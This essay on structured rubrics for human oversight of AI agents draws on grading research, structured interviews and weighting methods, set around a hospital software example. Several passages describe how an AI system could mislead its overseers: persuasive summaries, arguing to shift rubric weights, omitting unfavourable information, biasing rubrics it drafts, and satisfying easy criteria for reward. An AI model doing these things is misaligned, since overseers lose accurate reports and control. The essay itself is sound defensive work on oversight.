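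Sadler is right, and no experiment is needed to show it, that a finite list will sometimes leave out what matters. The practical questions are how often this happens and whether overall impressions do better. Sadler concedes that traditional holistic grading, in which a grader gives one overall judgement, has well-documented faults. Graders become more lenient or severe over a long session, carry impressions over from one piece of work to the next, and let what they know about a student affect the grade. He hopes for better forms of holistic grading rather than a return to the old ones.

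An overseer of AI systems has a further reason to distrust an overall impression, because a fluent explanation can improve the impression without improving the work. Sadler's case also assumes a grader who understands the whole piece, but an overseer who can't check thousands of lines of code may be judging mainly the summary. Sadler exempts technical tasks from the objection when measurable criteria such as correctness, efficiency and robustness cover everything people mean by quality. Parts of the hospital change fit that description, but such criteria don't fully capture whether the new form is humane to use at the end of a night shift. An experienced nurse's unease may be better evidence of that than any score.

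An overseer can write in advance that any serious concern the rubric doesn't cover will go to a second person. Sadler notes that published grading criteria almost never include such a rule, so graders must either ignore what they have noticed or adjust the scores for it without saying so.

### Yes-or-no checks, longer lists and reusable rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for AI models, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic rubrics, which break each dimension into yes-or-no checks. Atomic rubrics have become popular for judging AI outputs, partly because graders seem to agree more when using them. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with 2,593 criteria for AI agents that do research, compared yes-or-no grading with a three-option version that allowed partial credit.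 On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between people and AI judges was between 0.72 and 0.76 with yes-or-no grading, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with partial credit.

Having fewer ways to disagree could account for 17 of the roughly 20 points of this difference, because random guessing would score about 0.50 on this measure with two equally common options and 0.33 with three. Yes-or-no checks also lose information. If the only criterion is whether staff can restore the old system within an hour, a recovery time of 5 minutes counts the same as one of 55.

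It makes sense to use yes or no where the overseer would act on a clear limit, such as whether patient data stay private, and a graded scale where more is better and the overseer may have to trade it against something else. Long numerical scales are of little use unless someone can describe the difference between a 6 and a 7. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales and found that people and AI judges agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5, though not on every type of task. However, agreement doesn't show which scale produces the most accurate scores. With either yes-or-no or graded criteria, overseers sometimes can't tell whether an output meets a criterion. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with AI judges, notes that some submissions don't contain enough information, so a rubric should state how to handle these cases. Otherwise, one overseer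 may count a missing log file as a pass and another may count it as a failure.

Adding criteria helps as long as each one captures something that matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge two criteria from a human-written rubric, it picked the better of two answers 75.4% of the time, and with up to eight it reached 85.3%. But two of the automated methods they tested produced an average of 13 to 15 criteria per task, more than 70% of which matched nothing in the human rubrics, and those lists still missed over half of what the human experts had included. Sadler adds that criteria that seem distinct on paper are often hard to tell apart once grading begins. Splitting a criterion also changes how much it counts. If a rubric has five narrow checks on the explanation and one on reversibility, all weighted equally, the explanation counts five times as much as reversibility, so the overseer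 has to adjust the weights.

A general rubric covers a family of tasks, such as every change to the hospital's software. The hospital can write it months before anyone has a stake in a particular change, reuse it and compare results across changes. But wording broad enough for every change tends to be vague about each one. A rubric for a single task can mention interpreters and nightly backups, but someone has to write it each time, perhaps under the same deadline that makes approval tempting. *RubricRAG* (2026) offers some evidence for combining the two. Scores from AI-written rubrics came closest to scores from human-written ones when the models had first seen existing rubrics for similar questions. An overseer could keep a general rubric for all software changes and add two or three criteria for the task at hand.

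### Who should write it

Zhang and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence that it matters who writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers chosen to be difficult, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. In a sample of 100 pairs, two people picked the better answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, where guessing would have given 50%. Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, but overseers most need a good rubric on difficult ones.

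In one task, a user asked for a program that would convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and to define which queries it would handle. The AI-written rubric made "all cases" a requirement, along with particular software tools the user had never requested. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over one that was honest about its limits. In another task, a user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The AI-written rubric rewarded an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate.

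The system under evaluation should not draft the rubric for its own work. A model that misinterprets a task can put the same mistake into both the output and the criteria, even without any intent to deceive, and the output will then pass. A model that aims for approval could also deliberately favour criteria its output meets or leave out one it fails. A proposed rubric is also an argument about what should count, so an overseer who reads it loses some of the protection that committing to criteria in advance is meant to give.

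When developers use a rubric as a reward, they train the model to give whatever answer scores highest, as *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) points out. The paper tests whether AI-written rubrics reward dishonest answers to questions that the available evidence can't settle.

AI models' preference for their own work is a further reason for caution about letting them draft rubrics. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this preference can significantly skew scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Not every model family showed it strongly, and it was weaker on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, every AI judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect,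 and revealing which model had written each answer reduced it only slightly. If models favour their own kind of answer when they score, they may well favour it when they choose criteria, but neither study tested that.

AI can still help with writing a rubric. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a Gemini model correctly predicted people's preferences between generated images 75.9% of the time without a rubric and 79.2% with one it had written. With a rubric from a much smaller model made by another company, it reached 77.5%, about half the improvement. An AI-written rubric can thus be better than none, though it can still be far worse than one written by a careful person. It is safer to have a different AI model look for gaps after people have finished their own draft, because they can then judge each suggestion against a list they made independently.

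The people who write the rubric should know the work and be affected by the result, and should not gain from a quick approval. For the hospital, that might mean a nurse and a technician rather than the manager who commissioned the agent. They could follow Zhang and colleagues' procedure, in which two experts drafted each rubric separately and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. The hospital should be more willing to keep criteria that only one of them listed, since the nurse may be the only person who thinks of interpreters. It should also limit who can change the rubric's wording afterwards, particularly if an AI judge will apply the rubric. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits to a rubric can shift an AI judge's preferences while benchmark checks still look normal.

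## Rating one criterion at a time, as structured interviews do

An overseer can misuse even a good rubric by reading the agent's whole explanation, forming an opinion of the change and only then filling in the scores. The likely result is what psychologists call the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects judgments of the others. A confident account of the tests, for example, can make the recovery plan look better too. Fixed weights don't prevent this. If one favourable impression leads the overseer to give correctness, reversibility and time saved an 8 each, the weighted average is 8 whatever the weights are.

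Interviewers have the same problem with job candidates. Some employers deal with it by controlling what interviewers ask, what they score and when they may form an overall view.

### What makes an interview structured

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and then makes an overall judgement. In a fully structured one, every candidate answers the same questions in the same order. The interviewer rates several qualities separately on anchored scales, which describe what earns each rating, and forms an overall view only after completing all the ratings.

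The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed an early structured interview for the Israeli army in 1956, after noticing that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which Kahneman wrote with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony for MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how interviewers began to score six attributes separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings had. An intuitive rating was also useful if the interviewer made it after scoring the attributes, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

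Only some parts of this method fix criteria in advance.

| Feature | What it controls | Does it fix criteria in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities chosen before the interview | What counts | Yes |
| Anchored rating scales | What earns each score | Yes |
| Same questions in the same order | What evidence the interviewer collects | Only indirectly |
| Separate ratings | Whether one impression spreads to other scores | No |
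| Overall view last | Whether a verdict influences the scores | No |

Structured interviews combine asking every candidate the same questions, fixing the criteria in advance, and rating each criterion separately. Evidence that they work therefore supports the combination, and only partly supports fixing the criteria in advance. An interviewer could ask identical questions and still decide afterwards that charm matters most, or could stick to an agreed list of qualities but let a firm handshake raise all the ratings.

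### How well structured interviews predict performance

Researchers measure an interview's validity by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance at work, usually as rated by a supervisor. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. If the correlation is 0.42, candidates who score one standard deviation above the mean in the interview will, on average, perform 0.42 standard deviations above the mean at work. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, this also means that when an employer picks two candidates at random, the one who interviewed better will turn out to be the better worker about 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.19, the figure is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

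Huffcutt and Arthur's 1994 meta-analysis was an early attempt to compare interviews by how structured they were. It is one of several reviews that Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) list as finding structured interviews more valid than unstructured ones, though by varying amounts.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that most hiring methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. A widely cited 1998 summary had put validity at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues revised these figures to 0.42 and 0.19, which made structured interviews the best predictor among the methods they compared.

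The figures fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues distrusted a standard correction. Employers can compare interview scores with job performance only for the people they hired. If they hired only high scorers, the scores vary little, and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust the correlation upwards to correct for it.

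The right correction depends on how the employer chose its staff. If it used the interview to hire the top half of applicants, the standard deviation of interview scores falls to 60% of its original value, so the correction should be large. But in many studies, researchers interview existing employees, whom the employer usually chose by some other method. If that method's results correlate at 0.5 with interview scores, hiring the top half leaves the standard deviation at 92% of its original value, and the correction should be less than 10%. Earlier meta-analysts often estimated the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of employees too. In a 1994 meta-analysis by McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, the correction came from 14 of 245 studies and raised the figure for structured interviews from 0.37 to 0.51.

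Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged the reasoning behind the revision in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Critics point out that a lack of data on range restriction doesn't mean there was none, and that older studies found similar correlations for applicants and employees, which suggests that both groups had similarly restricted scores. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they do favour correcting when the necessary information exists. They argued that it usually doesn't, and that leaving out the correction in those cases understates validity only modestly.

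For an overseer, the gap between the two kinds of interview matters more than either figure. Under the heaviest range restriction that Sackett and colleagues considered plausible, the figures would rise only to 0.45 for structured interviews and 0.21 for unstructured ones. The gap would close only if unstructured interviews needed a much larger correction than structured ones, which is possible in principle. The size of the gap is less certain. Without the disputed correction, McDaniel and colleagues' data give 0.37 and 0.27, while a 2014 meta-analysis gives 0.45 and 0.18, so the gap is nearly three times as large in the newer set of studies.

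Validity also varies widely among structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues' estimates imply that about one in ten has a validity below 0.18, which is slightly worse than the average unstructured interview. An organisation can't assume its own version works just because structured interviews work on average.

A newer meta-analysis, *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025), may be less favourable. It examined how well interviews predict performance when they are meant to measure particular qualities. According to *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), from the trade site Recruiting News Network, the data covered more than 30,000 people, and interviews explained about 9% of the variation in job performance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, roughly halfway between Sackett and colleagues' two figures. According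 to the same article, accuracy was low for both structured and unstructured interviews.

### Feeling informed by an interview

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested whether an unstructured conversation is harmless when the interviewer already has good evidence. Each of 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's previous average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most also predicted the average of a second student, whom they had not met, from background information alone.

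The predictions correlated at 0.61 with actual grades without an interview, but only at 0.31 with one. Using the previous average as the prediction would have given a correlation of 0.65. Dana and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken people's use of good information.

In one version of the experiment, the interviewees secretly stopped giving real answers halfway through and instead answered yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. No interviewer exposed the trick. When asked whether the interview had provided valuable information, these interviewers gave an average rating of 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for those who received honest yes-or-no answers. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

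The loss of accuracy is less well established than the false sense of being informed. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (0.28) as without one (0.26). When Dana and colleagues pooled the two experiments, interviews still lowered accuracy. However, the first experiment used only seven sets of grades and the second only eight, so the results may partly reflect whose grades they were. Students who watched a recording of random answers still judged it genuine 19 times out of 32.

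Dana and colleagues also describe a job candidate who impressed a panel by staying composed after arriving 25 minutes late. She had the wrong start time and thought she was early. Arrogance would have explained her calm just as well, but the panel asked nothing that would have revealed the real reason.

For the hospital's overseer, test results are like the previous grades, and a chat with the coding agent is like the interview. The chat may contain something important, but the overseer's feeling of having learned a lot from it is weak evidence that they did. Similarly, judges who questioned a single AI consultant became more confident without becoming more accurate. It therefore makes sense to score the test results before starting the chat.

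### How much of the benefit comes from fixing criteria?

Most comparisons of structured and unstructured interviews change several things at once, so they can't show which change helped. Huffcutt (1992) tried to separate the effects of these changes in the dissertation *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure*, by classifying interview studies along five dimensions of structure and comparing their validity. More standardised questions were consistently associated with higher validity. Interviewers also did best when they rated candidates on several specified criteria, rather than giving a single overall rating or rating every answer.

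This is some support for fixed criteria, but it comes from comparing different studies, and employers who specify criteria may also train their interviewers better. Even a perfect comparison with overall ratings would mix two possible causes, because interviewers with specified criteria both know beforehand what counts and judge each quality separately. The benefit could come entirely from the separate judgements.

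Researchers could isolate the effect of timing by showing everyone the same recorded interviews. Half the participants would choose their criteria before watching and half afterwards, and all would rate each criterion separately. The researchers would then check which group's ratings better predicted performance at work. The police chief experiment varied the timing in a similar way, but it measured bias rather than accuracy. The interview research therefore gives an overseer good reason to adopt the practices of structured interviews together, but the evidence for committing to criteria early still comes mainly from the hiring and child care experiments.

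Huffcutt's finding about rating every answer also suggests that judgements can be split too finely. Yes-or-no checks still help establish facts, but it is probably better to group them under a criterion and score that criterion once than to grade each paragraph of the agent's explanation.

### From interviews to other decisions

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony adapted the structured interview for decisions such as whether to buy a company or fund a start-up, and called their method the mediating assessments protocol. A mediating assessment is a rating of one important aspect of the decision, made before anyone discusses the decision as a whole.

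Suppose a company's board is considering an acquisition. The team that investigates the deal writes a chapter on each key issue and ends it with a rating of how strongly its evidence favours the deal, regardless of how important the issue is. Directors then go through the chapters in order and accept or change each rating, first individually and then as a group. They make no general comments about the deal until all the ratings are on display, unless someone discovers a problem that would end the deal by itself, such as accounting fraud. In an interview reported by NZ Herald, Kahneman described one of this protocol's essential purposes as "basically to delay intuition".

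There is little direct evidence that the protocol works. Members of a venture capital firm told the protocol's inventors that it saved time and led to distinctly better decisions on several investments, but MIT Sloan Management Review acknowledges that its effects would take years to measure. The best argument for the protocol is that it resembles structured interviews.

The protocol also does less than an overseer needs. Kahneman and Sibony say in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* that they designed it mainly to reduce noise, the unwanted variation between judgements that should agree. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the assessments explicit weights, because executives dislike mechanical decisions and want room for intuition. This may suit a board, but AI arguments can still sway the weights if an overseer leaves them open until the end. Overseers can follow the protocol's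 order of work while keeping the weights and decision rule they committed to.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose the coding agent submits its change to the booking system with a 40-page explanation. Before the overseer opens it, a colleague sorts the material into a folder for each criterion. Test results and code go in the correctness folder, the log of a trial restoration goes in the reversibility folder, and timings from a clinic's reception desk go in the time-saved folder. The agent's summary, which praises the change as a whole, goes in a separate folder that the overseer opens last.

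The overseer scores correctness first, because there is no point in scoring the other criteria if the system books patients into the wrong clinics. The tests show only a minor display fault, so the overseer gives an 8, writes a sentence explaining why and closes the folder.

According to the restoration log, technicians needed six hours to bring back the old system. Under the hospital's rubric, anything over an hour earns at most a 3. The agent also comments in the folder that staff will probably never need the old system, since the new one passed its tests. This may be true, but it is an argument about correctness, which already has a score, so reversibility still gets a 3.

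Finally, the timings show that receptionists finish bookings much faster, which earns a 9 for time saved. The record now looks like this:

| Criterion | Material read | Score | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (50%) | Test results and code | 8 | One display fault and no booking errors |
| Reversibility (30%) | Restoration log | 3 | Restoration took six hours |
| Time saved (20%) | Reception desk timings | 9 | Large saving on most bookings |

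The total is 6.7, so the change fails under a rule that requires 7. The overseer then reads the summary for the first time and records an overall view beside the scores, such as "I would approve this, because we are unlikely to need the old system." That view doesn't change the scores, but if the rubric allows it, the disagreement could be a reason to ask a second person.

If the overseer had read the summary first, a good impression from the test results might have raised the reversibility score to 5. The total would then have been 7.3, enough for approval, and the overseer might never have noticed that this impression had added the extra two points.

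After moving on to the next criterion, the overseer should still revise an earlier score if a new fact bears on it. If the overseer learned from the reception desk timings that two patients had received the same appointment, they should reopen the score for correctness and note which fact changed it. They shouldn't reopen a score because of a general feeling that the change now seems better than it did an hour ago.

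### How an AI's argument differs from an interviewee's answers

A job candidate has limited time and answers one question at a time, in an order the interviewer chooses, but an AI system can address every criterion at once and at any length. It can mention the same strength under each heading, or write ten pages about a weak recovery plan and half a page about good test results. An overseer who reads from beginning to end considers the criteria in the order the system chose.

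The hospital can regain some of the interviewer's control by asking the agent a fixed set of questions, one criterion at a time, with a length limit for each answer. For reversibility, it might ask what would happen to today's bookings if staff restored the old system tonight. Asking the same questions about every change also makes the answers easier to compare. The agent can answer each question in a new session, so its answer on reversibility doesn't build on what it just wrote about the tests.

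Different people can score different criteria. A technician who scores reversibility without reading about the time savings can't be swayed by them. This follows the protocol's advice that people assessing one aspect of a decision should not be influenced by the other aspects, though it takes more staff. If the hospital can't spare the extra people, someone other than the overseer should at least sort the material, because whoever sorts it sees the whole case.

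An interviewer usually has several candidates to compare, but an overseer often has a single output and an explanation of why it is good. The venture capital firm had a similar problem judging founders, so it kept a list of founders it had met and asked which of them a new founder most resembled on each quality. The hospital could keep a similar list of past software changes. A six-hour restoration is harder to present as normal when the overseer can see that the last five changes took under an hour to undo.

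Rating criteria separately can hide problems that appear only when several are considered together. For example, a new form might save receptionists time by skipping the step where they read the appointment back to the patient. The timings would look excellent and the software would pass its tests, but more patients would turn up on the wrong day. The overseer can notice such connections when forming the overall view at the end, provided they reread the evidence in all the folders and not just the agent's summary.

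## Setting weights, minimum scores and the decision rule

After rating each criterion separately, the overseer still needs a way to turn the ratings into a verdict. Suppose the hospital has to move its patient records to a new database. An AI system has drawn up two plans and recommends Plan B. Before reading the recommendation, the overseer scores both plans from 0 to 10 on four criteria. A cheaper plan gets a higher cost score.

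| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.4 | 7 | 7 |
| Reversibility | 0.3 | 9 | 4 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 5 | 8 |
| Clarity | 0.1 | 5 | 9 |

Without the weights, the overseer could defend either choice, because Plan A is much easier to undo and Plan B is cheaper and clearer. If the AI system then argues that the budget is tight, the overseer can choose Plan B and truthfully say that the rubric included cost.

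The weights decide between the plans through the same weighted total as before, *S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*. Plan A gets 2.8 + 2.7 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 7.0, and Plan B gets 2.8 + 1.2 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 6.5. Weights act as exchange rates between criteria, so here one point of reversibility is worth one and a half points of cost. Plan B scores five points lower than Plan A on reversibility, which takes 1.5 off its total. It scores three points higher on cost and four higher on clarity, which together add only 1.0.

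### How small a change of weights reverses the verdict

Suppose nobody disputes the scores, but the AI system persuades the overseer to move some weight, δ, from reversibility to cost. Plan A's total falls by 4δ and Plan B's rises by 4δ, so Plan A's lead becomes 0.5 − 8δ. The lead disappears when δ is 0.0625. Plan B therefore wins if the overseer lowers reversibility from 30% to 23% and raises cost from 20% to 27%.

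The same calculation works for any two criteria. Let *dᵢ* be Plan A's score minus Plan B's on criterion *i*, and let *L* be Plan A's lead. Moving weight δ from criterion *i* to criterion *j* reverses the verdict if δ exceeds *L*/(*dᵢ* − *dⱼ*), provided that *dᵢ* is larger than *dⱼ* and criterion *i* has more weight than that limit. The verdict is most sensitive to a move from reversibility to clarity, where the limit is 0.5/9, or about 0.056. A move from correctness to cost would have to exceed 0.167. No move from cost to clarity could reverse the verdict, because the limit is 0.5 and cost has a weight of only 0.2.

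Overseers should calculate how much a weight must shift to reverse the verdict, using old or invented plans while they choose the weights, and again using the real scores before they read the AI's recommendation. An overseer who knows that a shift of seven percentage points would reverse the verdict can recognise that a request to "give the budget a little more emphasis" could change the outcome. The decision rule could also require a second person to review any verdict that a shift of less than 10 percentage points would reverse.

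A small change in weights can reverse the verdict on a single output just as easily. The change to the booking system scored 0.3 below its threshold, and moving 0.05 of weight from reversibility to time saved would have raised its score enough for approval.

### Minimum scores

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A plan with perfect scores for correctness, cost and clarity would get 7.0, the same as Plan A, even if nobody could undo it. Developers who use rubrics to train AI models have the same problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones, and that training for a higher reward pushes models towards doing so.

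A minimum score prevents this. If the hospital requires at least 5 for reversibility, Plan B's score of 4 rules it out whatever the weights are. Anyone who still favours Plan B has to argue that it deserves a higher score, and a colleague can check that claim against the rubric's description of a 5.

*KWBench* (2026), a test of AI models on professional work, gives a score of zero to any output that fails a mandatory criterion. Its reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it is written up. An output that meets every mandatory criterion starts at 0.40 and can reach 1.0 on other merits. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below half marks, or if two or more are only partly satisfied.

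A criterion with a minimum doesn't always need a weight. In *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long professional projects, fatal flaws carry zero weight and graders check for them separately. This would suit patient privacy, since the hospital must not expose anyone's records but has no reason to give extra credit for keeping them private. Reversibility should have both a minimum and a weight, because restoring the old database in ten minutes is better than restoring it in an hour.

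Overseers should apply the minimums before they compare the remaining options. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026), a paper on a ranking method, shows how a disqualified option with extreme values can distort the ranking of the others. This can happen when scores depend on which options are in the set. Suppose the most expensive plan gets 0 for cost, the cheapest gets 10, and the rest are scored proportionally in between. If the only plans cost £60,000 and £50,000, they are ten points apart. If a disqualified £10,000 plan stays in the comparison, they are only two points apart, and cost counts for a fifth as much. Scales with fixed descriptions avoid the problem.

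When a plan must meet a minimum score, a tiny difference in that score can decide whether it is rejected, so each minimum needs a description that leaves little room for disagreement. Having many minimums also causes more sound plans to be rejected. If an overseer has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound plan on each minimum, and the mistakes are independent, a rubric with ten minimums will reject about 40% of sound plans. Minimums are better reserved for failures that the hospital would refuse to accept whatever the plan's other strengths.

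### Ties and missing information

Exact ties are common when a rubric consists of yes-or-no checks. With the weights above, a plan that passes only correctness and clarity would tie at 0.5 with one that passes only reversibility and cost. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge groups of answers. One model ranked 75% of the groups entirely correctly with graded scores, but only 31% when the researchers converted the same scores to yes or no, partly because many answers tied.

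Near-ties also need a rule, because scores are imprecise. Choosing the rule before anyone knows which plan it will favour matters more than exactly what the rule is. Suppose every score for the two plans contains an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The error in Plan A's lead then has a standard deviation of 0.77, which is larger than the lead itself, and there is roughly a one in four chance that Plan B is really ahead. The hospital might decide that the more reversible plan wins whenever the two totals are within 0.8 points.

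Missing information is harder to handle. If Plan A came without cost figures, the overseer might drop cost and rescale the other weights to add up to 1. Plan A would then get 6.0/0.8 = 7.5, more than it got with its true cost score of 5. An AI system could therefore raise its plan's total by leaving out information about the criteria on which the plan does badly.

Working out the range of possible totals is safer. Without a cost score, Plan A could total from 6.0 to 8.0, and it beats Plan B's 6.5 only if its cost score is above 2.5, so the overseer needs the figures. If Plan B's clarity score were missing instead, Plan B's total could not exceed 6.6, and the overseer could choose Plan A without waiting. When the missing information concerns a criterion with a minimum score, the plan shouldn't pass until someone supplies it.

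### Formula or judgement?

An experienced overseer may prefer to decide case by case how to weigh the four scores. Psychologists have compared this approach with using a formula since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject, and formulas have usually done better.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) provides the most relevant comparison for hiring and admissions. It combined 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas had used closely matched information about the same people, though the experts often had more. The formulas' predictions of job performance correlated with actual performance at 0.44, and the experts' at 0.28. An employer choosing between two random candidates would therefore pick the better worker about 65% of the time with the formula and 59% with the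 experts.

The formulas' advantage was smaller for other outcomes. The correlations were 0.58 and 0.48 for grades, 0.42 and 0.36 for career advancement, and 0.47 and 0.46 for other measures of academic success. When Kuncel and colleagues used the most cautious estimate of how well the fitted formulas would work on new people, the advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes but didn't reverse. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found similarly uneven results in research on health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

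Experts lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent. They may give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next, and these adjustments rarely improve their predictions. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a case in which doctors recorded useful information but combined it poorly. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. These ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

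More surprisingly, Dawes claims that the formula's weights hardly need to be good. He and a colleague compared human judges with three kinds of formula: one with random weights of the correct sign, one with equal weights, and one with weights fitted to one set of cases and tested on another. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, averaged over judges and over 10,000 sets of random weights.

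| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

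Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and beat fitted weights in three of the four available comparisons. Some of these figures are imprecise. For example, the correlation of 0.19 for Oregon's admissions committee comes from 23 students, so its 95% range runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. But later meta-analyses had similar results, and the case for using some formula is strong.

All of these studies concerned predictions, which researchers could compare with what happened. The hospital's weights also express what it values, which no later outcome can test. The research gives an overseer good reason to apply the same weights to every plan, but it is much less useful for judging whether those weights are right.

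### When exact weights matter

Equal weights would have reversed the verdict on the database plans, giving Plan A 6.5 and Plan B 7.0. This is consistent with Dawes, whose results concern how well a formula ranks many cases. When options that do well on one criterion also tend to do well on the others, different weights produce similar rankings. Dawes gives the example of two totals, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y*, which correlate at 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are unrelated. But if *X* and *Y* have the same spread and a correlation of −0.8, the totals have zero correlation. Weights matter most when every option is better on some criteria and worse on others. Shortlists often look like this because someone has already removed the plans that were bad at everything.

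Research on AI judges suggests that weights usually make a modest difference. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and scores fixed and combined the scores in other ways, which changed accuracy by between −1.67 and +0.27 percentage points. Replacing AI-written rubrics with human-written ones raised people's accuracy by 31 points in the study by Zhang and colleagues. An overseer with an hour to spare should probably spend most of it looking for missing criteria rather than adjusting weights.

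A criterion's actual influence can also differ from its stated weight. If almost every plan gets a 7 or 8 for clarity, clarity will rarely decide anything, even with a weight of 40%. Dawes therefore says that forecasters must put test scores and grades on a common scale before adding them up. However, rescaling the criteria so that their scores vary equally can magnify small, meaningless differences. When Fan and colleagues equalised how strongly each criterion affected the total, the share of groups that the AI judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70%. It makes more sense to set each weight by asking how much it would matter to go from the worst description on that criterion's scale to the best.

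### Ways to choose the weights

Equal weights are quick to set and hard to rig in favour of a particular plan once the list of criteria is fixed. But they work badly when a rubric mixes essential criteria with trivial ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that gets the capital of France wrong but outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

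Assigning each criterion a percentage weight requires comparing all the criteria at once. Yang and colleagues tested this approach on six benchmarks, with an AI model choosing the weights. Compared with equal weights, accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. Having the model compare two criteria at a time instead raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points. These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers tuned two settings of their method for each benchmark.

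One way to set weights comes from the mathematician Thomas Saaty. People state how many times more important one criterion is than another, for every pair, and a calculation finds the weights that best fit all the answers. The comparisons can also reveal contradictions. If the overseer considers correctness twice as important as cost, and cost twice as important as clarity, then correctness should be four times as important as clarity. If the overseer instead rates correctness and clarity about the same, at least one of the three judgements needs another look. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from six for four criteria to 66 for twelve.

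"Twice as important" is still abstract, so it helps to check the weights against concrete trades. The hospital's weights imply that it would accept a plan two points worse on reversibility if the plan were more than three points better on cost. The overseer can convert those points into hours of recovery time and pounds. If the trade looks absurd, the weights are wrong, and it is much better to discover this before an AI system uses it to argue for its own plan.

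A third approach is to infer the weights from past decisions. The overseer scores old plans and finds the weights that best reproduce which ones the hospital approved. Dawes calls this bootstrapping. In one study, formulas built from the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists predicted diagnoses better than 26 of the psychologists did, apparently because each formula applied its psychologist's policy consistently. But equal weights did even better in all five of Dawes's comparisons. Fitting also needs a lot of data. Dawes mentions 15 or 20 cases per variable, so a four-criterion rubric would need 60 to 80 past decisions. And if persuasive explanations had led the hospital to neglect reversibility for years, the fitted weights would give it too little weight as well.

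*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that AI judges can assess some criteria, such as length, much more reliably than others, such as tone. Giving unreliable scores less influence may be sensible when training a model, but an overseer who did this would risk giving most of the weight to whatever is easy to measure. The overseer should first try to describe the difficult criterion better.

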